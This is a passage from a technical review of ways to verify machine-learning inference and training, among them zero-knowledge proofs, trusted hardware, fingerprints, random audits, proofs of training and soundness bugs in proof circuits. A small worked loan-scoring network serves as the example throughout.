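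Speeding up one part of a prover does not always make the whole prover faster. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have saved time, but the total time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. One change was a standard shortcut for adding many points on an elliptic curve, whose fixed overhead outweighed the time it saved on small sums. Specialised chips for speeding up proofs may have the same problem. Of the twenty designs Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on neural networks.

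### Comparing published figures

zkLLM's 803-second proof covers processing 2,048 prompt tokens to produce one new token, whereas zkAgent's figure is for a whole text. Dividing 803 seconds by 2,048 tokens therefore gives a figure close to zkAgent's, 0.39 seconds per token, but it doesn't measure the time to prove each new token. If each new token needed a separate 803-second proof, a 500-token answer would take more than four and a half days to prove.

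Differences in hardware can be just as misleading. The noze review cites a system called zkPyTorch that takes 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single processor core. Attestable's figure is almost 8,000 times faster, for a larger model, but it is for a data-centre GPU, so the ratio is weak evidence of which method is better.

Systems also differ in numerical precision, field size and security level, and some figures leave out preparation time. In tests by Xia and colleagues, DeepProve took 295 to 460 seconds to prepare a model, longer than the 270 seconds it needed to prove a 64-token text. Preparation time therefore matters to someone who needs a single proof, though a provider with many requests can ignore it.

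Reported timings can even come from an incomplete proof. The version of zkLLM that Xia and colleagues tested did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a prover could change the weights and still pass verification. Its timings show how the program spends its time, but a secure version might take longer.

The best way to compare the systems is to run them on the same machine, with the same model and text length. Xia and colleagues did this for one of DeepProve's published results and measured 57 tokens per minute on a similar server, compared with the published 64.

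### Substitutes for a full proof

Someone who cannot afford a full proof can choose a cheaper check with a weaker guarantee.

| Method | What the user has to trust | Extra computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | the chip maker and the software on the protected machine | little | software flaws, wrong settings, physical attacks |
| Replay with a referee | at least one of the servers | at least one more run | servers that collude |
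| Fingerprints | that a cheaper model cannot imitate the fingerprint | a few tokens, or one run by the checker | small changes |
| Lightweight proofs | that cheating leaves errors in many places | milliseconds | errors in only a few places |
| Random audits | that the provider cannot predict the checks | depends on the number of checks | rare cheating |

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change it. The processor signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program. A user can check that the attestation matches the published code before sending a prompt. To establish which model gave the answer, the program must also check the model's weights against a known fingerprint.

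This is much faster than a cryptographic proof and keeps the prompt private. But an attestation identifies the program without showing that it is secure. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two failures that became known in November 2026. At the provider Phala, intruders got into a server that was running in a developer mode, which bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code inside the protected area. Volunteer reviewers had noticed months earlier that NEAR AI's server had no password on its control functions, but they missed the flaws that made an attack possible.

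The hardware did not fail in either case. Both services were selling privacy rather than proof of which model had answered, but an attacker who can run code on the server could also change the answers. Physical attacks are another risk, and noze notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated ones from the protection it promises for the H100.

### Replay with a referee

If two servers run the same model and give different answers, a referee can find out which is wrong without repeating the whole calculation. Suppose one server says that the example network gives s = 1 at (3, 2), and the other, which left out h₂, says that s = 3. The referee asks both for their intermediate values and receives (4, 2) and (4, 0). They agree about h₁, so the referee only has to calculate

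h₂ = ReLU(3 + 2 − 3) = 2,

which shows that the second server is wrong.

In a larger network, the servers first commit to all their intermediate results. The referee then asks each server for its result at the midpoint of the calculation. If these match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times, each time on the half that contains the error, narrows a calculation of a million steps to a single step to check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of this kind.

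The method works only if at least one server is honest, because if both give the same false answer, there is no dispute to settle. Both servers need the weights, so the method suits openly available models best. Honest servers must also get identical results, which requires integer arithmetic or tightly controlled floating-point settings. A user who believes the servers colluded has no reason to accept the result.

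Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, use two servers differently. Both may be dishonest, as long as they do not collude, and neither learns the user's prompt. The user checks the result using data the model's owner has published. The servers do no more work than for ordinary inference, and a user can run the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with 179 MB of storage instead of 140 GB.

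### Fingerprints

An activation fingerprint is a short summary of a model's intermediate values, which the provider sends with its answer. Someone who has the weights can run the finished text through the model once and compare the resulting values with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding differences. This is quicker than generating the answer again but gives only statistical evidence of which model was used.

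Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, propose a fingerprint that the user can check without running the model. The user hides three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and sends everything encrypted. The provider calculates logits for all the tokens without being able to read them. The user then compares the logits for the three hidden tokens with a list that a trusted party prepared in advance. A modified attention mask separates the hidden tokens from the rest of the prompt, so they do not affect the answer.

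Pal and colleagues measured how far these logits moved under different conditions. Rounding differences between honest runs moved them by at most 11. Compressing the weights to 8 bits moved them by at least 3,499, and a single step of further training moved them by at least 471. A distance limit of 15 to 20 would therefore catch a provider that used a compressed or retrained model.

Smaller deviations are harder to detect. If a provider tried to guess where the hidden tokens are and process only those, its chance of guessing correctly in a 100-token prompt would be one in 177,000. But if it left out only one token, it would pass the check 97% of the time. Leaving out one token would save very little work, so the method is better at detecting a cheaper model than at detecting deliberate tampering.

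The encrypted calculation also takes a lot of computation. Pal and colleagues used a variant of this method to verify one run of a 7-billion-parameter model about 15 times faster than with the best cryptographic proof available to them. They made this comparison before Anthropic released FlashProve, so the advantage may no longer hold.

### Lightweight proofs

Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the calculation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values with a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random output and recalculates it from the committed values in the previous layer. It then picks one of those values at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input.

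Suppose the lender leaves out h₂ and reports s = 3 at (3, 2). It commits to the hidden values (4, 0), which are consistent with this score because 4 − 0 − 1 = 3. The verifier picks one of the two hidden values to check. It finds no error if it picks h₁, but if it picks h₂, it gets 2 instead of 0 and rejects the result. One check therefore has a 50% chance of catching the lender, and ten independent checks have a 99.9% chance.

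Checking single values throughout the network works less well than checking a path from output to input. Anchuri and colleagues found that when the provider used a different model, the errors were mostly in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss them. A path always includes the later layers.

Their experiments with an image classifier and Llama 2 7B always detected a model that behaved very differently. They also tried and failed to construct false intermediate values that would pass. But a better attack could still work, and a provider that alters only a few values is more likely to escape detection. The proof also reveals some intermediate values and weights, so it does not suit a provider that wants to keep its model secret.

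### Random audits

A customer or regulator can also check a random selection of answers. If a provider cheats on 1% of its answers, the chance that 500 randomly chosen answers are all honest is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The chance of finding at least one false answer is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%,

assuming that each check always detects cheating. This hardly depends on how many answers the provider gives in total, as long as the number is large.

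Rarer cheating takes more checks to detect. If 0.1% of answers are false, 500 checks have a 39% chance of finding at least one, and it takes about 4,600 checks to raise that chance to 99%. If a provider falsifies one answer in a million, 500 checks have a 0.05% chance of finding a false answer.

Full proofs take much less computation overall if the provider proves only the answers an auditor selects. If a provider uses FlashProve to prove 500 out of a million similar answers, and each proof takes 72 times as long to compute as the answer itself, its total computing time rises by 3.6%. The provider must not know which answers the auditor will choose until it has given them all. It should also sign each answer so that it cannot later deny having given it.

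If a model is openly available, customers can audit a provider without its help. In *DiFR* (2025), the auditor sends queries with greedy decoding and repeats them on a trusted copy of the model. The paper includes a small test of companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. A provider that recognises the audit queries could answer them honestly and cheat on the rest, so the queries should look like ordinary requests. Greedy decoding may make this difficult if most customers use random sampling.

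Penalties can deter a provider that cheats to save money. If cheating saves one cent per answer and the auditor checks one answer in 2,000, a fine of more than $20 for each false answer found makes cheating unprofitable on average. But a provider may gain much more from a single false answer, such as the refusal of a particular loan, so anyone who depends on that answer should ask for a proof of it.

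## Proving how a model was trained

A proof of inference covers one run of a finished model. Training takes thousands or millions of steps, and in each one the trainer runs the model on some examples, works out how every weight affects the errors, and adjusts the weights. Researchers have produced proofs of complete training steps for image classifiers with 10 million parameters and of fine-tuning steps for language models with 13 billion, but nobody has proved the whole pre-training of a large language model. Methods that need less computation check a sample of the steps or test the finished model.

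### One training step

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures the model's errors, and the gradient shows how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The trainer moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η·gₜ

Here Wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, gₜ is the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and η is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move.

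The example network refuses the applicant at (4, 4), who repaid the loan. Suppose the lender takes one training step on this applicant, with a target score of 1, the loss ½(s − 1)² and a learning rate of 0.01. The proof has to cover four things:

1. Batch selection: the applicant's record is in the committed dataset, and the declared order assigns it to this step.
2. Forward pass: the network gives h = (4, 5) and s = −2. This part is a proof of inference.
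3. Gradients: the loss changes at a rate of s − 1 = −3 per unit of score, so the gradients for the two output weights are −3·4 = −12 and −3·5 = −15. Backpropagation, which continues this calculation layer by layer towards the input, gives the gradients for the first layer.
4. Update: the lender subtracts 0.01 times each gradient. The output weights change from 1 and −1 to 1.12 and −0.85.

With all nine numbers updated, the score at (4, 4) is 1.21, so the network now approves the applicant. It still classifies the other three applicants from the earlier audit correctly.

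For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, backpropagation needs two more, one to compute the gradients of the weights and one to carry the gradients back to the previous layer. Sum-check can prove these like any other matrix product, but a training step involves about three times as much multiplication as inference. ReLU adds little to the work of proving. In zkDL, Sun and colleagues use the same sign bit to prove both ReLU's output and its gradient, which passes through unchanged if the bit is 1 and becomes zero if it is 0.

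Rounding causes more trouble in training than in inference because weight updates are small. At scale 4, the smallest possible change to a weight is 0.25, so rounding to the nearest value would cancel eight of the nine updates in the example. Training therefore needs a much finer scale. Many trainers also use the Adam method, which keeps two running averages for every weight, so the proof has to carry these averages from step to step along with the weights.

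### Joining the steps

Each step's proof refers to one commitment to the weights before the step and another to the weights after it. The verifier checks that each step starts from the commitment the previous step ended with, which stops the trainer from joining pieces of different runs. With recursion, the verifier needs to check only the last proof.

Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, works this way. After committing to the dataset, the prover repeats the following steps:

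1. Run one step of gradient descent on a small batch.
2. Commit to the new weights.
3. Prove the step with a version of GKR designed for gradient descent.
4. Combine this proof with the proof of all earlier steps.

The trainer doesn't have to decide in advance how many steps to run, because after each step it has a valid proof of the training so far. Kaizen also uses polynomial commitments whose openings the prover can merge, which reduces the work of checking one proof inside the next.

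In tests with VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. The proof was 1.36 MB and took 103 milliseconds to check. The prover needed at least 224 times less memory than with general-purpose recursion. Liang and colleagues report a shorter proving time of about 15 minutes per step. At these speeds, proving a single pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16, or 3,125 steps, would take 33 to 48 days, and training usually needs many passes.

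zkDL had taken a different approach in 2023. Its prover commits to the values going into and coming out of every ReLU, which separates the calculations in between, so it can prove them in any order. It stacks calculations of the same shape from different layers and steps into one large table and proves them with a single sum-check. Stacking N multiplications adds only about log₂ N rounds, whereas separate proofs would take N sum-checks.

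With zkDL, Sun and colleagues used a GPU to prove an update on 64 images in less than a second, for an eight-layer network that also had about 10 million parameters. Kaizen's proving speed was over a thousand times lower, partly because VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in each image and so does more arithmetic than its parameter count would suggest. Checking a zkDL proof takes longer as the number of steps grows, while Kaizen's checking time stays the same.

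### Fine-tuning and decision trees

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a particular task. A popular method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves each large weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of rank 8 together contain 65,536. Because W stays fixed, the prover can commit to it once and reuse that commitment in every training step.

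*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues) proves that the forward pass, backpropagation and update of a LoRA step were computed correctly. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving a step takes 122 to 249 seconds on one A100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as running it. LoRA changes few weights, but the gradients still have to pass through the whole model, and the proof has to cover that calculation.

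Xia and colleagues, who include one of VeriLoRA's developers, measured somewhat longer times for texts of 2,048 tokens: 253 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters and 327 seconds for one with 13 billion. The larger model needed 45 GB of GPU memory, too much for a 40 GB card. For the smaller model, proving took 5,000 to 11,000 times as long as ordinary training, depending on text length.

Proving 1,000 training steps at 253 seconds each would take about three days, and checking the separate proofs would take another 11 hours. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a way to avoid checking each one separately by combining the step proofs into one proof for each pass over the data, then combining those into one proof for the whole run.

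For some models, checking the result of training is easier than repeating it. XGBoost, which is widely used for tables of financial or medical data, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier trees. Each tree sorts records with questions such as "is the income above $15,000?" At every branch, the training program tries many questions and keeps the one with the highest gain, a measure of how much splitting the records that way reduces the errors.

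Repeating this search inside a proof is slow, mainly because the prover must hide which records go down which branch. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finished trees instead. The prover sends every record through each tree, adds up the errors at each branch, and proves that the chosen question has the highest gain and that the values at the ends of the branches are correct. The check succeeds only if XGBoost would have produced exactly these trees from the committed data. Because all the trees are already known, the prover can check them in parallel.

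ZKBoost needs a version of XGBoost that uses fixed-point numbers, and this version's accuracy came within 1% of the standard version's. For random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, the protocol was three to six times as fast as an earlier system, Sparrow. ZKBoost also hides the shape of the trees by filling unused branches with dummy questions. But the verifier has to take part in the protocol, so the lender would have to repeat it for each new regulator.

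### Choosing the seed and the data order

Even when training is done correctly, the trainer can influence the result by choosing the order of the examples. Suppose the lender trains the original example network on the applicants at (3, 2) and (4, 4), both of whom repaid, taking one step on each with the same settings as before. If (3, 2) comes first, the first step changes nothing because that applicant's score already equals the target of 1. The second step then raises the score at (4, 4) to 1.21.

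If (4, 4) comes first, that step also raises the score at (3, 2) from 1 to 3.05. The next step corrects this overshoot but also lowers the score at (4, 4) to −0.21. The lender therefore approves this applicant with one order and refuses them with the other, and it could prove that either run was executed correctly.

A trainer can also influence the result by choosing the random seed, which usually determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If one seed in a thousand produces a model the trainer likes, the trainer can expect to find one after about a thousand private runs. To prevent this, the trainer should commit to the data and settings before anyone knows the seed. The seed can then come from public random bits, as in ZkAudit.

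*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers a public and a private way to select batches. With a public seed, anyone can compute which record numbers belong in each batch. In the private version, the prover hides the numbers and proves that the selected records belong to the committed dataset.

The two parties can also draw the seed together. The trainer commits to a random number a, the verifier replies with a random number b, and the seed is a + b modulo some large number. Neither party can control the seed as long as the other chooses at random. The verifier never sees a, so the seed stays secret. But a trainer could abandon a run it dislikes and ask for a new seed, so the verifier should record every run that starts.

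### Saving checkpoints for replay

Proof-of-learning, the best-known alternative to proving every step, relies on saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The trainer saves one every k steps and records which examples it used. To check the run, a verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and compares the resulting weights W′ with the trainer's next checkpoint W. The verifier accepts if

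d(W, W′) < δ,

where d measures the distance between the two sets of weights. The tolerance δ is necessary because GPUs can round differently from one run to the next. To save time, the verifier may repeat only the intervals in which the weights changed most.

This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that its security could not be established. They produced false training records that passed verification under many different settings, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. One cause is that nobody has an exact model of how far rounding can move the weights in honest training, so no value of the tolerance δ provably separates honest steps from false ones. Checking only the largest changes also lets a cheating trainer influence which steps the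 verifier repeats.

Someone who has stolen a finished model could try to invent a plausible training history for it. Ruling this out would require proving that inventing such a history always takes at least as much computing as training, which is an open problem in learning theory. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack of this kind, but concluded that a provably secure scheme would require a better understanding of how deep networks learn.

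Newer designs use commitments and random checks. In *OVIG* (2026), the trainer commits to its records before anyone chooses which intervals to check, so it cannot cheat only in the intervals that will go unchecked. A committee repeats the training in the chosen intervals, and the result is reliable only if most members are honest. The trainer may have to reveal its data in a dispute. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer commits to the weights, data and optimiser state at every step, and verifiers challenge some steps. The commitment to the weights is also a fingerprint that later verifiers can compare with any checkpoint.

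### Proving one property

A regulator may care about only one property of a model, and proving that property can be much easier than proving the whole training run. In zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues prove how well a finished language model predicts text. The auditor chooses a measure and an acceptable range, and then the trainer commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them.

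The loss is usually the sum of −log p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. The auditor can use the same protocol to compare losses between two groups or to measure the loss on a single private document. An unusually low loss on the document suggests that the model memorised it.

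Proving time does not depend on how long training lasted. With 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the model's main operations, so a complete proof would take longer. The name zkLLMPoT stands for zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the proof does not show how the model was trained, so a trainer could pass with a model copied from someone else.

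Other properties depend on the training itself. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a model. Formally, take two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models. The probability that training produces a model in that set may differ between the datasets by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. (This ε is unrelated to the distance in local robustness.)

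The definition concerns the probabilities of different results, so the finished model alone cannot show that training met it. Testing the training program from outside is not enough either. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) gives the example of a program that produces its normal results unless someone activates a backdoor, which makes it output the training data instead.

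The usual method, DP-SGD, first limits the length of every example's gradient in each training step. For the applicant at (4, 4), the gradient has nine entries and a length of about 31.2, so with a limit of 10, the trainer would multiply each entry by 0.32. DP-SGD then adds random noise to the batch's total gradient. A proof has to show both operations, and the trainer must not be able to choose the noise, since it could choose zero. A jointly drawn seed prevents this while keeping the noise secret.

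Luck and colleagues discuss one such system, Confidential-DPproof. Liang and colleagues say it can take around 100 hours even for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Xia and colleagues list a newer system, VeriDP, at 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example for models with up to 11.2 million parameters.

Luck and colleagues point out that the trainer still chooses the data. A limit on the effect of one record gives a person much less protection if the dataset contains a hundred copies of their record. They suggest that people could sign the records that describe them.

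### Showing that a model is close to the best

For some models, the prover can show that the trained weights are close to the best possible ones without proving each training step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) do this in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* because a trainer who picks the random seed can bias a model even while training it correctly. Their proof limits the distance between the trained weights and the best ones, so the choice of seed can make little difference. The proof's size does not depend on the number of training steps.

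The method works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where training cannot get stuck in a false low point of the loss. If the loss also curves upwards by at least some known amount in every direction, a small gradient means that the weights are close to the ones that minimize the loss. The method does not work for deep neural networks because their loss is not convex.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask a more general question: can a verifier check that a model is nearly the best of its kind, whatever produced it? Let L(h) be the probability that a model h misclassifies a new case, and L* the lowest such error among all models in an agreed class. Both parties have access to examples. For a chosen margin m and a small probability p, the protocol must meet two conditions:

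- With an honest prover, the verifier obtains a model with L(h) ≤ L* + m, with probability at least 1 − p.
- Whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier accepts a model with L(h) > L* + m with probability at most p.

A looser version of the definition replaces L* with a fixed multiple of it.

The verifier can estimate the model's error, L(h), without help. About 4,600 random labelled examples are enough to get within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. But if the error is 12%, the verifier does not know whether another model could have achieved 3%. Finding out usually requires learning a model from scratch, which can take far more data.

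The main result is that checking a model can require much less data than learning it. For one class of models with complexity d, learning takes on the order of d examples and checking takes only about √d. For another broad class, the prover must request labels for inputs it chooses, while the verifier needs only random examples. For some other classes, checking takes almost as many examples as learning. These results concern mathematically simple classes, and nobody has a comparable protocol for large language models.

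### A proposal for frontier pre-training

Governments have begun to regulate the largest AI models according to the computing used to train them. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Regulators currently rely on developers' own figures. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a way to check these figures and other claims about training, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. It combines commitments, random checks and independent observation of the network that connects the trainer's machines:

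1. Before training, the trainer commits to the procedure, the dataset and the starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. At every step, the trainer publishes Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in each layer. A device that the auditor trusts records hashes of the data passing between machines.
3. The auditor signs the commitments received so far, which the trainer can then no longer change, and reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and values to check.
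4. The trainer reruns the chosen calculations and proves in zero knowledge that the results match its commitments and the network record.

The network record matters because a trainer could otherwise commit to a consistent set of values from a run that never took place.

The proof covers the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding. Freivalds' check does not work here, because W·(B·v) and D·v are rounded differently and can differ even when the GPU multiplied the matrices correctly. The prover therefore recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 10⁻²⁰. The chance rises to 1% if 0.1% of the entries are wrong, and to 63% if 0.01% are wrong.

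Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the extra cost for a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, assuming training costs $100 million.

| Source of cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| making the GPUs' results repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | estimate |
| storing the weights from the last 100 steps (81 TB) | under 0.1% | estimate |
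| proofs for random checks | about 0.33% | estimate |
| total | about 2–10% | mostly extrapolated from the first row |

Some settings that make results repeatable reduced the measured speed of communication between GPUs by 64 to 89% for one common operation. The estimate assumes that this slowdown will have little effect on total training time.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs for training at about 5×10⁵. Most of the difference from that estimate comes from checking much less. Checking randomly chosen entries reduces the work for a full step by a factor of about 82,000. Proving that step would still cost about $14,000, compared with about $1,000 for the step itself in a run of 100,000 steps.

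The budget therefore allows only ten full-step proofs, along with about 10,600 smaller checks. If a trainer cheated in 1% of the steps, ten full-step proofs would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of those steps. The smaller checks reach many more steps but examine only part of each. A trainer who used undeclared data in a few steps could easily escape detection.

Compute thresholds are easier to enforce, because exceeding one by a wide margin changes the whole run. Each proof includes a running total of operations and shows that this total is below the declared limit. A trainer who secretly used a larger model would have weight matrices of the wrong shape, and extra steps would show up in the network record. If a trainer used twice as much data as it declared, each randomly checked input would have a 50% chance of being undeclared, so seven checks would have a 99.2% chance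 of detecting this. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of these checks at $15,000 to $25,000. The checks cover only machines the auditor can observe, so they would not reveal a separate run in an undeclared data centre.

A deployable proof of concept would take roughly 36 months, according to the proposal, which also lists 13 open problems. One is matching the data on the network with the values in the trainer's commitments. Another is distinguishing cheating from hardware faults, since a run of this size might contain 100 to 1,000 random errors that an honest trainer could not reproduce. The design also does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, all of which are common in frontier training.

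Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider proving backpropagation the riskiest part of their protocol. Kaizen and zkDL have proved backpropagation for networks with 10 million parameters, but in integer arithmetic. The first goal is to prove it in native floating-point arithmetic for a language model with at least a million parameters. If that is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

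## Checking the proof system itself

An accepted proof supports a claim about a model only if the constraints match the specification of the computation, the protocol is sound, the software implements the protocol correctly, and the cryptographic assumptions hold.

| What has to be right | Typical error | How it shows | How people find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | a missing range check | the constraints accept two outputs for one input | solvers, altered witnesses, formal proofs |
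| Protocol | a gap in the published security proof | one attack works on every implementation | peer review, formal proofs |
| Software | a public value missing from the Fiat–Shamir hash | the same proof passes with a different statement | audits |
| Assumptions | a conjecture that turns out to be false | the security level is lower than advertised | cryptanalysis |

Ordinary testing misses most of these errors because an honest prover never triggers them.

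### Under-constrained circuits

A set of constraints, often called a circuit, is under-constrained if it accepts values that the intended computation could never produce. One way to express ReLU uses three constraints. For a pre-activation z and an output y, at scale 4 and modulo 97, they are:

- y·(y − z) = 0, so y is either 0 or z;
- y − z lies between 0 and 48;
- y lies between 0 and 48.

An applicant at (1, 1) has the input (4, 4) at scale 4, which gives pre-activations of 4 and −4. ReLU turns these into 4 and 0, so the score is 4 − 0 − 4 = 0, which means a refusal.

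Suppose the developer forgot the last constraint, the range check on y. The lender can then leave the second value at −4, which is 93 modulo 97. The other two constraints still hold because y − z is 0. The score becomes 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, which stands for 1, and the lender can prove an approval. Earlier, the lender got this result by dropping the ReLU, because the statement didn't specify the architecture. This time it does, and the verifier still accepts the false score. The range check would have made the proof fail, because 93 is too large.

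A circuit can also have a range check that is too loose. In an example from Cantina's *The 2026 guide to securing ZKPs*, a circuit divides 101 by 10 and only requires the remainder to be less than 101, when it should be less than 10. The circuit therefore accepts both the correct answer, 10 with remainder 1, and a wrong one, 9 with remainder 11.

A solver can look for such errors by searching for two different outputs that satisfy the constraints for the same input. For the faulty ReLU with z = −4, it would find 0 and −4. The tool Picus works this way. If it shows that no such pair exists, the constraints allow only one output for each input.

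A circuit with unique outputs can still compute the wrong function. Suppose the training software stores the matrix W by rows, but the circuit reads it by columns. For the input (3, 2), the pre-activations become 8 and −4, and the score is 7 instead of 1. Every input still has exactly one output, so Picus would find nothing wrong. Detecting this error requires a specification to compare the circuit with.

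### How often these errors occur

*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) analysed 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems reported between 2018 and 2024, the largest published count. Of these, 99 were in circuits, 23 in the software for proving and verifying, 13 in the surrounding applications and 6 in compilers. The vulnerabilities broke soundness in 124 cases, could block valid proofs in 14, and leaked private information in 3.

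Missing or inadequate constraints accounted for 95 of the 99 circuit errors. The most common causes were mistakes in translating program logic into constraints (34 cases), inputs without the necessary restrictions (25) and values that the program computed but never constrained (14). Most of the reports came from security audits, so the numbers partly reflect what auditors were asked to examine.

In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed attack by criminals. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on the blockchain service Aztec Connect that took about $2.1 million. It also cites a flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that went unnoticed for years and could have allowed counterfeiting.

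Kolozyan and colleagues tested six automatic tools on 70 real errors in Circom, a widely used circuit language. Together, the tools found 32 of the errors when given only the faulty part of the code, but with whole projects they found 11 of the 56 errors they could be tested on. They were good at finding unconstrained values but found none of the six errors in circuit design. By contrast, *zkFuzz* (2025) reported that its tool found 85 of 88 errors in its own benchmark, so a tool's published success rate may not carry over to other code.

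Circuit size is a particular problem for machine learning. Tools such as Picus can handle only thousands of constraints, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026), while the neural-network circuits that Xue and colleagues studied had up to 25 million.

### Testing with altered witnesses

For large circuits, a tester can run the computation correctly, change one of the recorded values and see whether the constraints still hold. Changing 0 to 93 in the ReLU example would reveal the missing range check. Choosing which value to change is difficult when there are millions.

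Wen and colleagues checked zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary program, such as one that runs a neural network, ran correctly on a simulated processor. They used the processor's specification and the way the proof systems represent numbers to derive 60 rules that the constraints must enforce. Their tool, BEAK, creates programs that exercise these rules, then changes values at the steps where each rule applies.

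BEAK detected a known error in OpenVM, which splits a 12-bit number into a lower part of eight bits and an upper part of four. The circuit allowed the upper part to have eight bits, so a prover could replace 4,095 with 8,191. Across six zkVMs, BEAK found 25 of 37 known errors and 14 new ones that the developers then fixed. The earlier tool from *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) found only five of the 37. It had already uncovered eleven errors when it was introduced, including one in the previously audited RISC Zero that earned a $50,000 reward.

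The compiler that produces the constraints can also introduce a fault by dropping a constraint that the developer wrote. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses altered witnesses to test the compilers for four circuit languages.

### Removing redundant checks safely

Developers could protect themselves by adding more checks than necessary, but this makes proving slower. The method that Xue and colleagues used to remove redundant checks from ezkl and zkml circuits has three stages:

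1. Work out what the constraints imply about each value, such as its range or some of its binary digits. Ignore any conclusion that could be wrong if numbers wrapped around the field.
2. Record which constraints and which other facts led to each conclusion.
3. Go through the checks that look redundant, one at a time. Remove a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything it enforced.

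For example, if one check limits a ReLU output to between 0 and 48 and the next layer limits it to between 0 and 30, the first check is unnecessary. The record from stage 2 lets the program reject circular arguments, in which two checks each justify removing the other. Xue and colleagues also proved the reasoning correct in Rocq, a program that checks formal proofs, and used Rocq to check each set of removals.

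The method removed 22–49% of the constraints from zkml circuits and 3–25% from ezkl circuits, which repeat fewer checks. The effect on proving time varied much more. For BERT-tiny, a small language model, removing a quarter of the ezkl constraints cut processor time from about 80 minutes to 22. For the image classifier MobileNet-v2, removing almost as large a share cut it by only 4%. These proof systems arrange values in a table, and proving time depends mainly on the number of columns and separate lookup arguments, so removing a check saves a lot of time only if it makes a column or lookup argument unnecessary.

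An exact solver took 11.4 hours to find the redundant checks in a circuit with 116 constraints. The new method found the same checks in 0.06 seconds.

The smaller circuit accepts the same witnesses as the original, so any error in the original remains. For instance, Xue and colleagues found that circomlib-ml, a library of neural-network circuits, lacked checks needed for soundness, and they had to add these before using it in their tests.

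### Audits of machine learning provers

ezkl is one of the few machine learning provers with a documented outside audit. Zkonduit's *EZKL* page states that the security firm Trail of Bits audited version 21.0.0, and Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (2025) lists the review as 11 weeks of work in March 2025. However, EZKL's *Security* page still describes the software as unaudited. It also warns that an under-constrained circuit could let a false statement pass. Anyone relying on the audit should check that it covers the version they use.

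Trail of Bits' *Axiom Halo2 Libraries* (2023) lists 29 issues found in a 14-week audit of circuit libraries built on the Halo2 proof system. Three were high-severity, including an under-constrained circuit.

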